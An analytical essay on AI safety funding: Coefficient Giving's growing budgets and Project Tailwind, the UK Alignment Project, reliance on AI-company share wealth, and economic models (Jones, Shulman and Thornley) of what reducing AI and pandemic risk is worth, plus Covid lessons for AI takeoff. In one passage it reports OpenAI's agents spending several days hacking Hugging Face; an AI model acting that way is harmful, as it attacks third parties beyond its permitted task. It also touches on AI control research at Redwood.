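In 2024 and 2025 Coefficient committed between five and six times as much to AI as to biosecurity, which includes preparing for pandemics. Both budgets roughly doubled in 2025 and then grew again, so the extra money for AI doesn't seem to have come from biosecurity. The ratio is a poor guide to how Coefficient ranks the two dangers, because it also depends on how many good proposals each field produces.

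The totals count commitments, some of which run for several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to use AI systems safely even if the systems are working against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If Coefficient counts all of a multi-year grant in the year it approves it, the 2026 total overstates the work funded that year. The budget is also concentrated. Those two grants, together with $160 million for a new alignment organization called Resolution and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, come to more than $300 million, nearly a third of the year's expected total.

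Even a billion dollars may not have changed the balance between safety and capability spending. In *About me and Manifund*, Austin Chen, founder of the grantmaking platform Manifund, estimated that the world spent $100 billion to $500 billion on frontier AI in 2025 and $100 million to $500 million on safety, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. His frontier figure includes applications, so it covers much more than capability research. He thought frontier spending was growing two- to fivefold a year. Coefficient's AI budget grew at a similar rate in 2026, nearly tripling. Chen expected safety spending to grow faster than AI spending over the next few years, partly because he thought people would come to worry about AI much more than about climate change.

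### Why the budget grew, and who decides

Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that when she and Moskovitz began giving, most people advised them to follow their passions. She said the advice "didn't get us very far", so they paid for research into which causes to support. That project became Coefficient.

Neglectedness can't explain why the AI budget grew so fast in 2026, since the field was becoming less neglected. Coefficient Giving gives two other reasons. One is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, now looks closer. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking cites rapid gains in capability, AI agents that write software, the frontier companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using the systems. Progress in capability, rather than an accident or near miss, therefore seems to have prompted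 the increase. Coefficient does mention an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but only to describe how Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate it.

The other reason is that Coefficient expects new donors. Organizations take time to hire and plan, so Coefficient wants to build them up before the money comes.

To spend faster, Coefficient now requires only two people to approve a typical grant, the investigator and one other. It approved the mathematics institute's grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. It still expects to turn down good proposals. One of its teams plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across longer timelines.

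The main constraint on AI safety grantmaking is staff time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world and expected them to direct over $1 billion a year soon, which would average at least $17 million to $33 million each. 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are too few staff to direct it.

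The field may have been short of both grantmakers and good projects, and the two shortages have different implications. Before the expansion, Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said a lack of staff was limiting its funding, but had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for money. Coefficient now reports many opportunities it is excited about. The field may have improved, or Coefficient may have become willing to fund riskier work as it came to expect advanced AI sooner. Spending totals don't show which explanation is right, and the value of additional funding depends heavily on the answer.

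### Project Tailwind

If too few projects are ready, a funder can try to create them. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind around September 2026 to call for people to found AI safety organizations. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with other industries whose failures cause serious harm. Aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors, but until recently AI had nothing similar. Coefficient thinks the bottleneck is a shortage of talented founders, so it is offering a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days.

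The sums are large for a field that recently ran on small grants. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three levels:

| Level | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea and build a team |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand an organization |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | not fixed | Back an exceptional team or expand a proven organization |

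Coefficient requires applicants to explain how their work would reduce catastrophic risk. It automatically filters out ideas with no direct link to that risk and submissions its systems flag as AI-written. Promising candidates then send a proposal covering their track record and plans, and the strongest get a short pitch meeting. Someone with a good idea can get pre-seed money before setting up a legal entity.

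Coefficient acknowledges that results are hard to judge. A charity has no growing revenue to show that its work is succeeding, and the outcome it wants, the absence of a catastrophe, is "nearly impossible to measure". Starting with smaller grants lets Coefficient watch a team for a few months before risking $20 million on it. In that time it can learn only whether the team hires well and finishes what it starts, so it will still have to use its judgment about whether the work makes a catastrophe less likely.

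Coefficient particularly hopes to attract people who work at frontier companies. A capability researcher who left to start a safety organization would add to safety work and, at least until the company hired a replacement, reduce capability work.

### When safety work would also advance capability

Tailwind screens projects for relevance to catastrophic risk, so work that also advances capability a lot could still pass. Funders publish their grants but seldom the proposals they reject, so outsiders can't tell how many proposals are rejected because they would advance capability.

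Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for customizing AI models. The company had just released two models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter, so it can't rely on monitoring users to prevent misuse. Computer security is an obvious worry, because a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. Thinking Machines suspects that detecting break-ins and hardening systems mostly help defenders, while evading detection mostly helps attackers. It wants researchers to find out whether training can improve the defensive skills while barely improving the offensive ones.

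Suppose an applicant proposes to improve a model's general computer security skills. A grantmaker could ask the applicant to train it only on defensive tasks and to test how well it fixes and exploits flaws before and after. If the model's success rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent at fixing flaws and from 40 to 42 per cent at exploiting them, the project has done what the funder wanted. If the rate for exploiting flaws rises to 58 per cent instead, the training has improved attack almost as much as defence, and the funder has a reason to stop the project or keep the model private.

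This is differential technological development applied to a single grant. It addresses misuse better than it addresses general capability gains, since a model that is better at repairing software is probably also a better programmer and so may speed up AI research. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in researchers learning to use its product.

In 2017, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made its best-known early grant, giving OpenAI $30 million over three years and receiving a seat on its board. It hoped mainly to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and the grant was small compared with what OpenAI later raised from investors. Whether the grant was a good one depends on how much that influence achieved, which is still disputed.

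Coefficient now prefers to fund charities, and expects to fund businesses only if they are public-benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. This excludes some ventures that would shift their work towards whatever sells. It is not a strong safeguard against advancing capability, because Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public-benefit corporations.

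### Safety money that rises and falls with AI shares

Most of the new donors Coefficient is preparing for got rich from AI. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that promise at $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the same price. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings will create the world's largest charitable organizations.

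Estimates of the annual flow are similar. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, according to Pollard. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected about $40 billion a year if both companies listed. Both figures cover giving to every cause, including global health and animal welfare. If a twentieth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026.

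None of this money is certain. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledges and that the value of the gifts depends on the share price. If the shares lost 80 per cent of their value, the founders' $112 billion would shrink to about $22 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so they are exposed to any fall in the price before then.

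Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the frontier AI companies are to crash, which he defined as a drop of something like 80 per cent in their valuations or revenue within two years. He wrote the questions in October for a meeting on AI safety strategy and collected comments from about five people who knew the subject. One commenter, though generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was "not that low". This person had got a figure of 10 per cent from Claude, which seemed, if anything, too low. Chen acknowledges that these are guesses.

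Chen also asked how much of the field's funding would be lost in such a crash. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and employees of AI companies are clearly exposed. He suspected that established donors, including Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, having several funders protects a safety organization less than it seems to.

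One reply was that losing this funding in a crash might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That works if the crash happens because the technology disappoints. Chen gave the different example of the government shutting Anthropic down in favour of a rival. Donors whose money is in Anthropic would lose it while capability research carried on elsewhere, perhaps at a company that cared less about safety. Share prices could also collapse because customers pay less than investors hoped, even as the models keep improving.

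The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes, drew its money from a cryptocurrency exchange and stopped in November 2022 when the exchange failed. Some organizations never received grants they were counting on. Donors with AI shares can reduce the risk of a similar loss by selling early and diversifying, and grantmakers can pay multi-year grants upfront. Coefficient, however, plans to expand organizations before the windfall. If the windfall never comes, those organizations will have larger payrolls and fewer donors to fund them.

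Even without a crash, the donors' wealth gives them a financial interest in how AI development goes. A strict limit on frontier training might be the best option for safety and still reduce the value of every promised gift. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations" and uses Redwood as the example. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate OpenAI's agents, and Redwood relies on a funder that expects much of philanthropy's new money to come from AI companies.

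### A public funder: the UK's Alignment Project

A government can pay for safety research from taxes, which don't depend on any one company's share price. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some projects also receive free computing power.

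The institute started from research questions rather than founders, publishing an agenda that divided alignment into problems for particular disciplines, such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. It invited specialists to apply even if they had never worked on AI safety. Its own researchers assessed the proposals with help from outside advisers, including Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. This approach suits problems that a few academics can work on for a year or two, but is less suited to building the large, permanent institutions that Tailwind wants. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution, led by the institute's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

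The British government has promised far more for AI itself than for AI safety. In June 2025 it pledged £1 billion to expand the country's public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, about 37 times the Alignment Project's total funding. It also set aside up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. The Alignment Project is only part of the AI Security Institute, which had a budget of around £66 million a year. At that rate, the institute would get £330 million over five years, and the two larger programmes together would get up to about four and a half times as much.

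This gap is far smaller than the one in private spending, mainly because the British government funds very little frontier research. The comparison is also rough, since much of the £1 billion won't go to capability research. Scientists use public supercomputers to study proteins and the climate, and safety researchers use them too.

The Alignment Project is not wholly independent of the AI industry. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business also support it. This matters less than it would for a charity that depended on such gifts, because the institute chooses the projects and the state could replace the money at little cost.

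### Critics on both sides

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about media coverage of technology, thinks that money from a small network of donors has given the fear of AI far more influence than it deserves. In October 2026 she put the network's funding at about $2.9 billion in past and projected grants. Her earlier count, in the Techdirt article *2023*, was half a billion dollars since 2014, mostly from Open Philanthropy. That count excluded funding for work on nearer-term problems such as privacy and fairness.

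The new total of $2.9 billion is plausible in size. Her half a billion and Coefficient's figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to about $2 billion, before counting other funders' recent grants. But half of that $2 billion is what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026, some of it for work in later years, so the $2.9 billion can't be what safety groups have already spent.

Weiss-Blatt's figures support the claim that the field is no longer poor and that a few donors have great power over it. If Coefficient loses interest in a question, researchers who study it may find no other funder. But the figures don't show that the money created the worry, because donors also seek out people who are already worried. And if funding discredits a position, the objection applies more strongly to the companies, since Anthropic alone spent about three times Weiss-Blatt's total on compute and infrastructure in the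 first half of 2026.

Effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, supplied many of the field's donors and researchers. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) thinks the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants other people to lead the opposition.

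The financial ties are real, but they don't determine how a donor will behave. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, yet his funding priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could cost him a lot of money if governments adopted them. A better test of Williams's charge would be whether the new Anthropic donors also fund such work once they can sell their shares.

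## What Covid-19 spending implies about the price of AI risk

None of the safety budgets described so far came with a published estimate of what reducing the risk is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to produce one with the methods governments use to decide how safe to make a road.

He began with Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 per cent of Americans. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid the disease. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. If the country gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a risk of 0.3 per cent, a similar sacrifice to reduce the risk from AI could be worthwhile.

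His other argument relies on the value of a statistical life rather than on pandemic spending. US agencies put that value at about $10 million. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP a year.

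### Two prices for a life

The two arguments imply very different prices. Four per cent of GDP per person, which is $85,000, comes to $3,400. Paying that to avoid a 0.3 per cent risk of death values a life at about $1.1 million. At $10 million a life, avoiding the same risk would have been worth $30,000 a person, or 35 per cent of GDP.

The amount worth spending to reduce AI risk depends heavily on the price chosen. At the Covid price, avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth about $11,000 a person, or 0.7 per cent of GDP a year for 20 years. The loss of 4 per cent of GDP was largely a one-off, and the same loss spread over a decade would be 0.4 per cent of GDP a year.

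Jones doesn't calculate the price per life that the Covid figures imply, but he concedes that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the best amount. He points to *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020), which estimated that society should have been willing to give up 28 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid the deaths, assuming a death rate of 0.44 per cent. In a talk recorded in the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he called the 4 per cent "if anything conservative". On his reading, then, the country did too little about Covid-19, and the low price doesn't show what lives are worth.

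A simpler explanation for part of the gap is the age of the victims. Hall and colleagues estimated that people who died of Covid-19 would otherwise have lived another 14.5 years on average. They valued each year at $270,000, or $3.9 million per death. The $10 million figure is for someone of about 40 with 40 years left. It is better for a catastrophe that kills people of every age, but wrong for judging the response to Covid-19. Using $3.9 million shrinks the gap from a factor of nine to about three and a half.

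The 0.3 per cent also counts people who died despite the precautions, when the price should be based on the deaths the precautions prevented. An early estimate cited by Hall and colleagues put the lives saved by social distancing at 1.24 million, or nearly 0.4 per cent of the population, which gives a price of about $0.9 million a life. The price would be $10 million if the precautions had saved only about 110,000 people. Lost output leaves out other harms, such as missed schooling and loneliness. If those were as large as the loss of GDP, the price per life would double.

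No one chose the 4 per cent figure, either. *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used mobile phone records to track visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. Consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 points of that. Most of the fall came from people choosing to stay away. A healthy 25-year-old who stays at home bears the whole burden but mostly protects other people, so private caution will tend to fall short of what would be best for everyone. This supports Jones's view that 4 per cent was too low, but it also makes the figure a poor measure of what a public would pay for safety if it decided collectively.

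A high value of life doesn't always justify doing more, either. In 2020 Schneider and Saphir of Reuters described a study by Federal Reserve economists, *Health versus Wealth*, that valued a life at $11.5 million and still found the shutdown about twice as extensive as it should have been. Hall and colleagues had asked what it would be worth to eliminate all the deaths, whereas the Federal Reserve team asked how far to take a measure that could prevent only some of them. Anyone setting a budget for AI safety faces the second question, since no amount of money is sure to eliminate the risk.

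### How the model sets a budget

Jones's model is an attempt to deal with this. Society chooses how much of its income to spend on mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the risk, and consumes the rest. At the end of a period, ten years in the base case, a catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen. If each person has income y and spends x on mitigation, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

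u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction people get from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts the future slightly. More spending reduces the first part of the sum and increases the second. The risk falls along a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀. Money can remove only a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly it does so.

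The budget is best when the satisfaction people lose by giving up the last dollar equals the satisfaction they gain from the lower risk, or u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)βV. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expressed this condition in dollars in his formal discussion of the paper. If a life is worth $10 million, society should keep spending until another dollar per person lowers each person's risk of death by only one in ten million.

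In the base case the initial risk is 1 per cent and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which takes the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Future generations count for nothing. Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, and he then varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the base case | Best budget, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
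|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because the true values are unknown, he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the length of the period from 5 to 20 years. Spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99 per cent of the removable risk. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent, typically because the risk was small and spending did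 little to reduce it.

The one-third is the share of cases within ranges that Jones picked, so it doesn't measure how likely mitigation is to be worthless. The average of 8.1 per cent isn't quite a recommendation, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which run matches reality, and the best single budget can differ from the average of the best budgets for each run.

### An error in the base case

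A more basic problem is that the base case seems to fail by the paper's own figures. Jones calculates that people would pay about 60 per cent of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of one year's GDP, and it eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. Each person would pay about $134,000 to lower their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, or roughly $40 million for each life saved.

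The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but includes only one of the ten years of mitigation spending, or about a tenth of the cost. Counting the full cost has the same effect on the best budget as making the risk ten times smaller, and it reduces the best budget to zero in the base case. In the simulation, spending nothing would be best in more than three-quarters of the runs instead of a third.

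This still leaves a case for a large budget, but it changes who should accept it. With the full cost counted, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and 8.3 per cent for someone who puts it at 5 per cent. Those two risk estimates are the median answers from the survey of AI researchers. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent would need another reason to spend, such as a belief that mitigation works better than Jones assumed, or concern for future people. Counting one future generation brings the best budget at 1 per cent risk back up to about 5 per cent of GDP.

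The simpler calculation avoids the error because it divides the total of $100,000 a person by 20 years. But it gives the most that people should pay to remove the entire risk, and no one is offering a way to do that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even at a very low estimate of the risk, society should be willing to pay at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. This figure has the same limit, because the paper's comparison assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain.

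### What a dollar of mitigation buys

In slides from August 2025, Jones stated the $100,000 argument and then added, "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" The model depends on the answer, but there are no data on it. As a placeholder, the model assumes that spending a year's GDP, around $31 trillion, would remove a quarter of the total risk.

At $10 million a life, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about $3.4 billion to the 340 million people in the United States, so the next $3.4 billion should go to mitigation if it would lower the risk by at least that much. Jones's more modest proposal is to spend $100 billion a year, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, which he thinks is easy to justify. Over ten years, the spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.97 per cent. On the base-case assumptions,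 it would achieve only about a third of that reduction, small as the reduction seems.

The best budget depends as much on the shape of the curve as on its height. On Jones's curve, the first billion dollars does about as much good as the hundredth, so if it's worth spending anything, it's usually worth spending a lot. This is why fewer than 2 per cent of his runs gave a best budget between zero and 1 per cent of GDP. Under the logarithmic returns described earlier, each doubling of the budget does equal good, and the first billions are by far the most productive. Some spending is therefore nearly always worthwhile, and the dispute is over how much. If each doubling of a ten-year budget lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, the best budget would be about $49 billion a year. At 0.1 points, it would be about $490 billion a year.

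Spending could even raise the risk. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (a factor of more than 1,000) asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and noted that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. The argument over human feedback and ChatGPT is an example. Jones's curve can't represent this, because risk on the curve never rises with spending.

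### A small field and a very large budget

In the September 2025 talk, Jones guessed that the world was spending $1 billion a year on AI safety and said this was too little by a factor of 100. The figures from Anthropic and Coefficient Giving show that spending has grown since then. But even $100 billion a year is well below what his modelling supports. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that amount as at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

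Research could not absorb that much money soon. It is about 300 times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026, and the field has a few dozen grantmakers. Lashkari pointed out that all investment in AI came to about 1 per cent of US GDP. By that figure, a safety budget of 1 per cent of GDP would match the whole industry's investment. Jones himself raised the question of what anyone would spend $100 billion on, and answered, "Clearly, I don't know."

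But his idea of mitigation goes beyond research. He suggests slowing down and focusing on narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which can help medicine by predicting the shapes of proteins but lacks general abilities. He would also tax AI chips, perhaps at ten times their price, and spend the revenue on safety research. Slowing down needs no extra researchers, and its cost is lost output. If AI were about to add 1 per cent to GDP, a year's delay would cost roughly 1 per cent of a year's GDP.

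Covid-19 is a better parallel for this kind of mitigation than for a research budget, since the 4 per cent was also lost output. The model doesn't cover such mitigation well because it assumes that AI brings the same growth whatever society spends on safety, so delay has no cost. Lashkari doubted that safety and growth could be treated separately, because most of the measures that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed in *Science* would also affect how AI develops.

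For the same reason, the model can't be used to decide how to divide research between safety and capability. It assumes that money for safety comes out of people's consumption while capability research carries on as before. A country could therefore follow Jones's advice in full by taxing its citizens, without moving any compute from capability research to safety research. Gan places the paper among growth models that trade safety against consumption, and his own model adds the option of taking compute from capability research.

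### Growth against the risk of extinction

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked what chance of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI otherwise raised economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, society should accept a chance of about one in three. If satisfaction levels off faster than that, the acceptable risk drops to between 2 and 5 per cent, since people who are already well off gain little from more goods and would lose everything by dying. It rises again to between 25 and 30 per cent if AI also halves the death rate from other causes, because forgoing AI would then mean more deaths too.

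These results assume that the only choice is between using AI and never using it. An extension of *The AI Dilemma* written for effective altruists adds the option of pausing to work on safety first, and allows for growth from sources other than AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. For example, a cure for cancer that arrives ten years late is still worth a great deal to most people alive today, though not to those who die in the meantime.

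Lashkari raised a technical point that supports the opposite conclusion. Studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income suggest that extra consumption loses its value more slowly than in any of Jones's main cases. Taken literally, these studies imply that society would accept an even greater than one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones finds such results unappealing, and most people would probably agree, but rejecting them means rejecting part of the evidence economists use to value life.

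### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

Lashkari also criticised the comparison with Covid-19. The pandemic caused countable deaths, and the costs of avoiding it were fairly clear, whereas both the AI risk and the nature of the investment are speculative. He thought climate change might be a better parallel because its trends are easier to predict, and the United States spends an estimated 0.6 to 1.2 per cent on mitigation and prevention. He also questioned the survey, since people tend to misjudge small probabilities, and quoted critics who objected to its funding and to questions framed around existential risk. With the cost counted in full, moving from a 1 per cent risk to a 5 per cent risk raises the best budget from zero to 8.3 per cent of GDP, so a biased survey could account for the entire result.

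He also doubted that a single calculation made in advance was the right tool. Governments will learn more about the danger as AI spreads, which is a reason to plan for changing the budget later. They might also prefer to judge each policy by the worst probability they consider plausible rather than rely on a probability that nobody knows, and that would usually favour spending more. He still called the paper "admirably bold" and urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

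In *Existential AI risk*, a reply published with the paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepted that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but doubted that it would spend anything like what Jones proposed. The $10 million figure comes from decisions about dangers such as car crashes, where a country that pays for safety keeps most of the benefit. If AI could kill everyone, a country that paid to prevent it would be protecting the whole world, and other countries could benefit without paying.

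She tested this on asteroids, which could also destroy a city or end civilisation. By her rough estimate, American efforts to find and deflect them cost $3 billion and, over ten years, took 12 in a million off the chance of an impact that would wipe out the US population. With 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved, at around $750,000 each. In a 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence.

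The asteroid price is close to the $1.1 million implied by Covid-19, so Jones's $10 million is well above what the United States has paid in either case. Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may care a lot but find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Under the second, spending so little is a mistake, and Jones's figure can still be right about what governments ought to do, though it would be a bad forecast of what they will do.

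### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more prevention than governments pay for, even if future generations don't matter. They think governments shouldn't appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, as some advocates of more spending do. That argument would justify almost any sacrifice today that slightly reduced the risk of extinction, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters wouldn't accept that.

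"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that together imply at least a 17 per cent chance over the next century of a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. An American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The paper proposes a package of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and assumes that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

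A catastrophe on this scale would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 181,500 American lives. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the benefit is still $646 billion, and about 80 per cent of it goes to people already alive. On the assumptions they consider most reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

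The calculation is sound within its limits, and unlike Jones's base case it passes its own test. Its main weakness is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement about what the measures would achieve. Shulman and Thornley defend this estimate by asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the ways the next decade might turn out.

Their argument is stronger for pandemics because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Outbreaks as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate put the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such outbreak from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

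AI has no such record, and it accounts for little of the package. Shulman and Thornley set aside up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. On their cautious assumptions, the AI money would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. But $10 billion over ten years is only $1 billion a year, about what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. The $10 billion is their estimate of what a particular set of projects would cost, so it doesn't rule out spending more. Justifying Jones's $310 billion a year would take evidence that the extra money lowers the risk enough to be worth spending, and neither paper provides any.

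## Whether Covid-19 shows that warnings are heeded

Economists have used Covid-19 to put a price on reducing AI risk, and AI safety researchers have used it to ask whether governments would act on a warning. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that most institutions had plenty of warning about the pandemic but failed to use it, and that they might also fail to use warnings about AI.

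### Krakovna's argument and Shah's reply

Her argument is about takeoff, the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. She used Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent today, so even a slow takeoff would feel fast. In a fast takeoff, very powerful systems would appear with little upheaval beforehand.

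Slow takeoff sounds safer because it gives people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious. Krakovna thought Covid-19 had offered the same chances:

- Experience: Health authorities had fought SARS, a disease caused by a related virus, in 2003. They learned from it, but the lessons didn't carry over well to a virus that people can spread without symptoms.
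- Warning signs: Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China. Most of them didn't use the time to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing.
- Consensus: As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to risk seeming to overreact.

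These were inexpensive precautions against a danger that experts widely recognised. Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for AI, where the danger is harder to picture and people can keep dismissing each new system as not real AI. She concluded that slow takeoff may not be much safer than fast takeoff unless institutions are more competent by the time general AI arrives.

She later added examples from later Covid-19 variants. Britain delayed locking down against Alpha because the government didn't want to cancel Christmas, and Britain and Canada imposed travel bans over Omicron when it was already spreading in both countries. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. That gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on warnings similar to those they have seen before. By the same reasoning, small AI disasters could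 prepare institutions for bigger ones.

Rohin Shah, who then edited a newsletter on alignment research, agreed that the response to Covid-19 had been poor but doubted that people could learn much about AI from it, because the pandemic brought many new problems at once. In an ordinary epidemic, for example, a country short of masks can buy them from one without the disease, but in 2020 nearly every country needed them. Shah expected misalignment to have worse effects in more powerful AI systems but much the same underlying causes, so researchers could study those causes in weaker systems.

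He also argued that most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough if AI takeoff lasts years. He added that because the aim in AI is to keep dangerous systems from coming into use, the fair comparison is with what society could reasonably have done before 2020 about a pandemic that nobody had yet seen.

Shah's claim about new problems met the most resistance. One commenter listed failures that had little to do with novelty: US regulators obstructed new tests, hospitals were slow to reuse protective equipment, and governments waited about three weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic already showed that they needed to. Shah conceded that this weakened his point about novelty, though not his points about time and prevention. Krakovna replied that a worldwide shortage of masks was predictable, and that safer laboratories and less contact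 with wild animals can prevent pandemics too.

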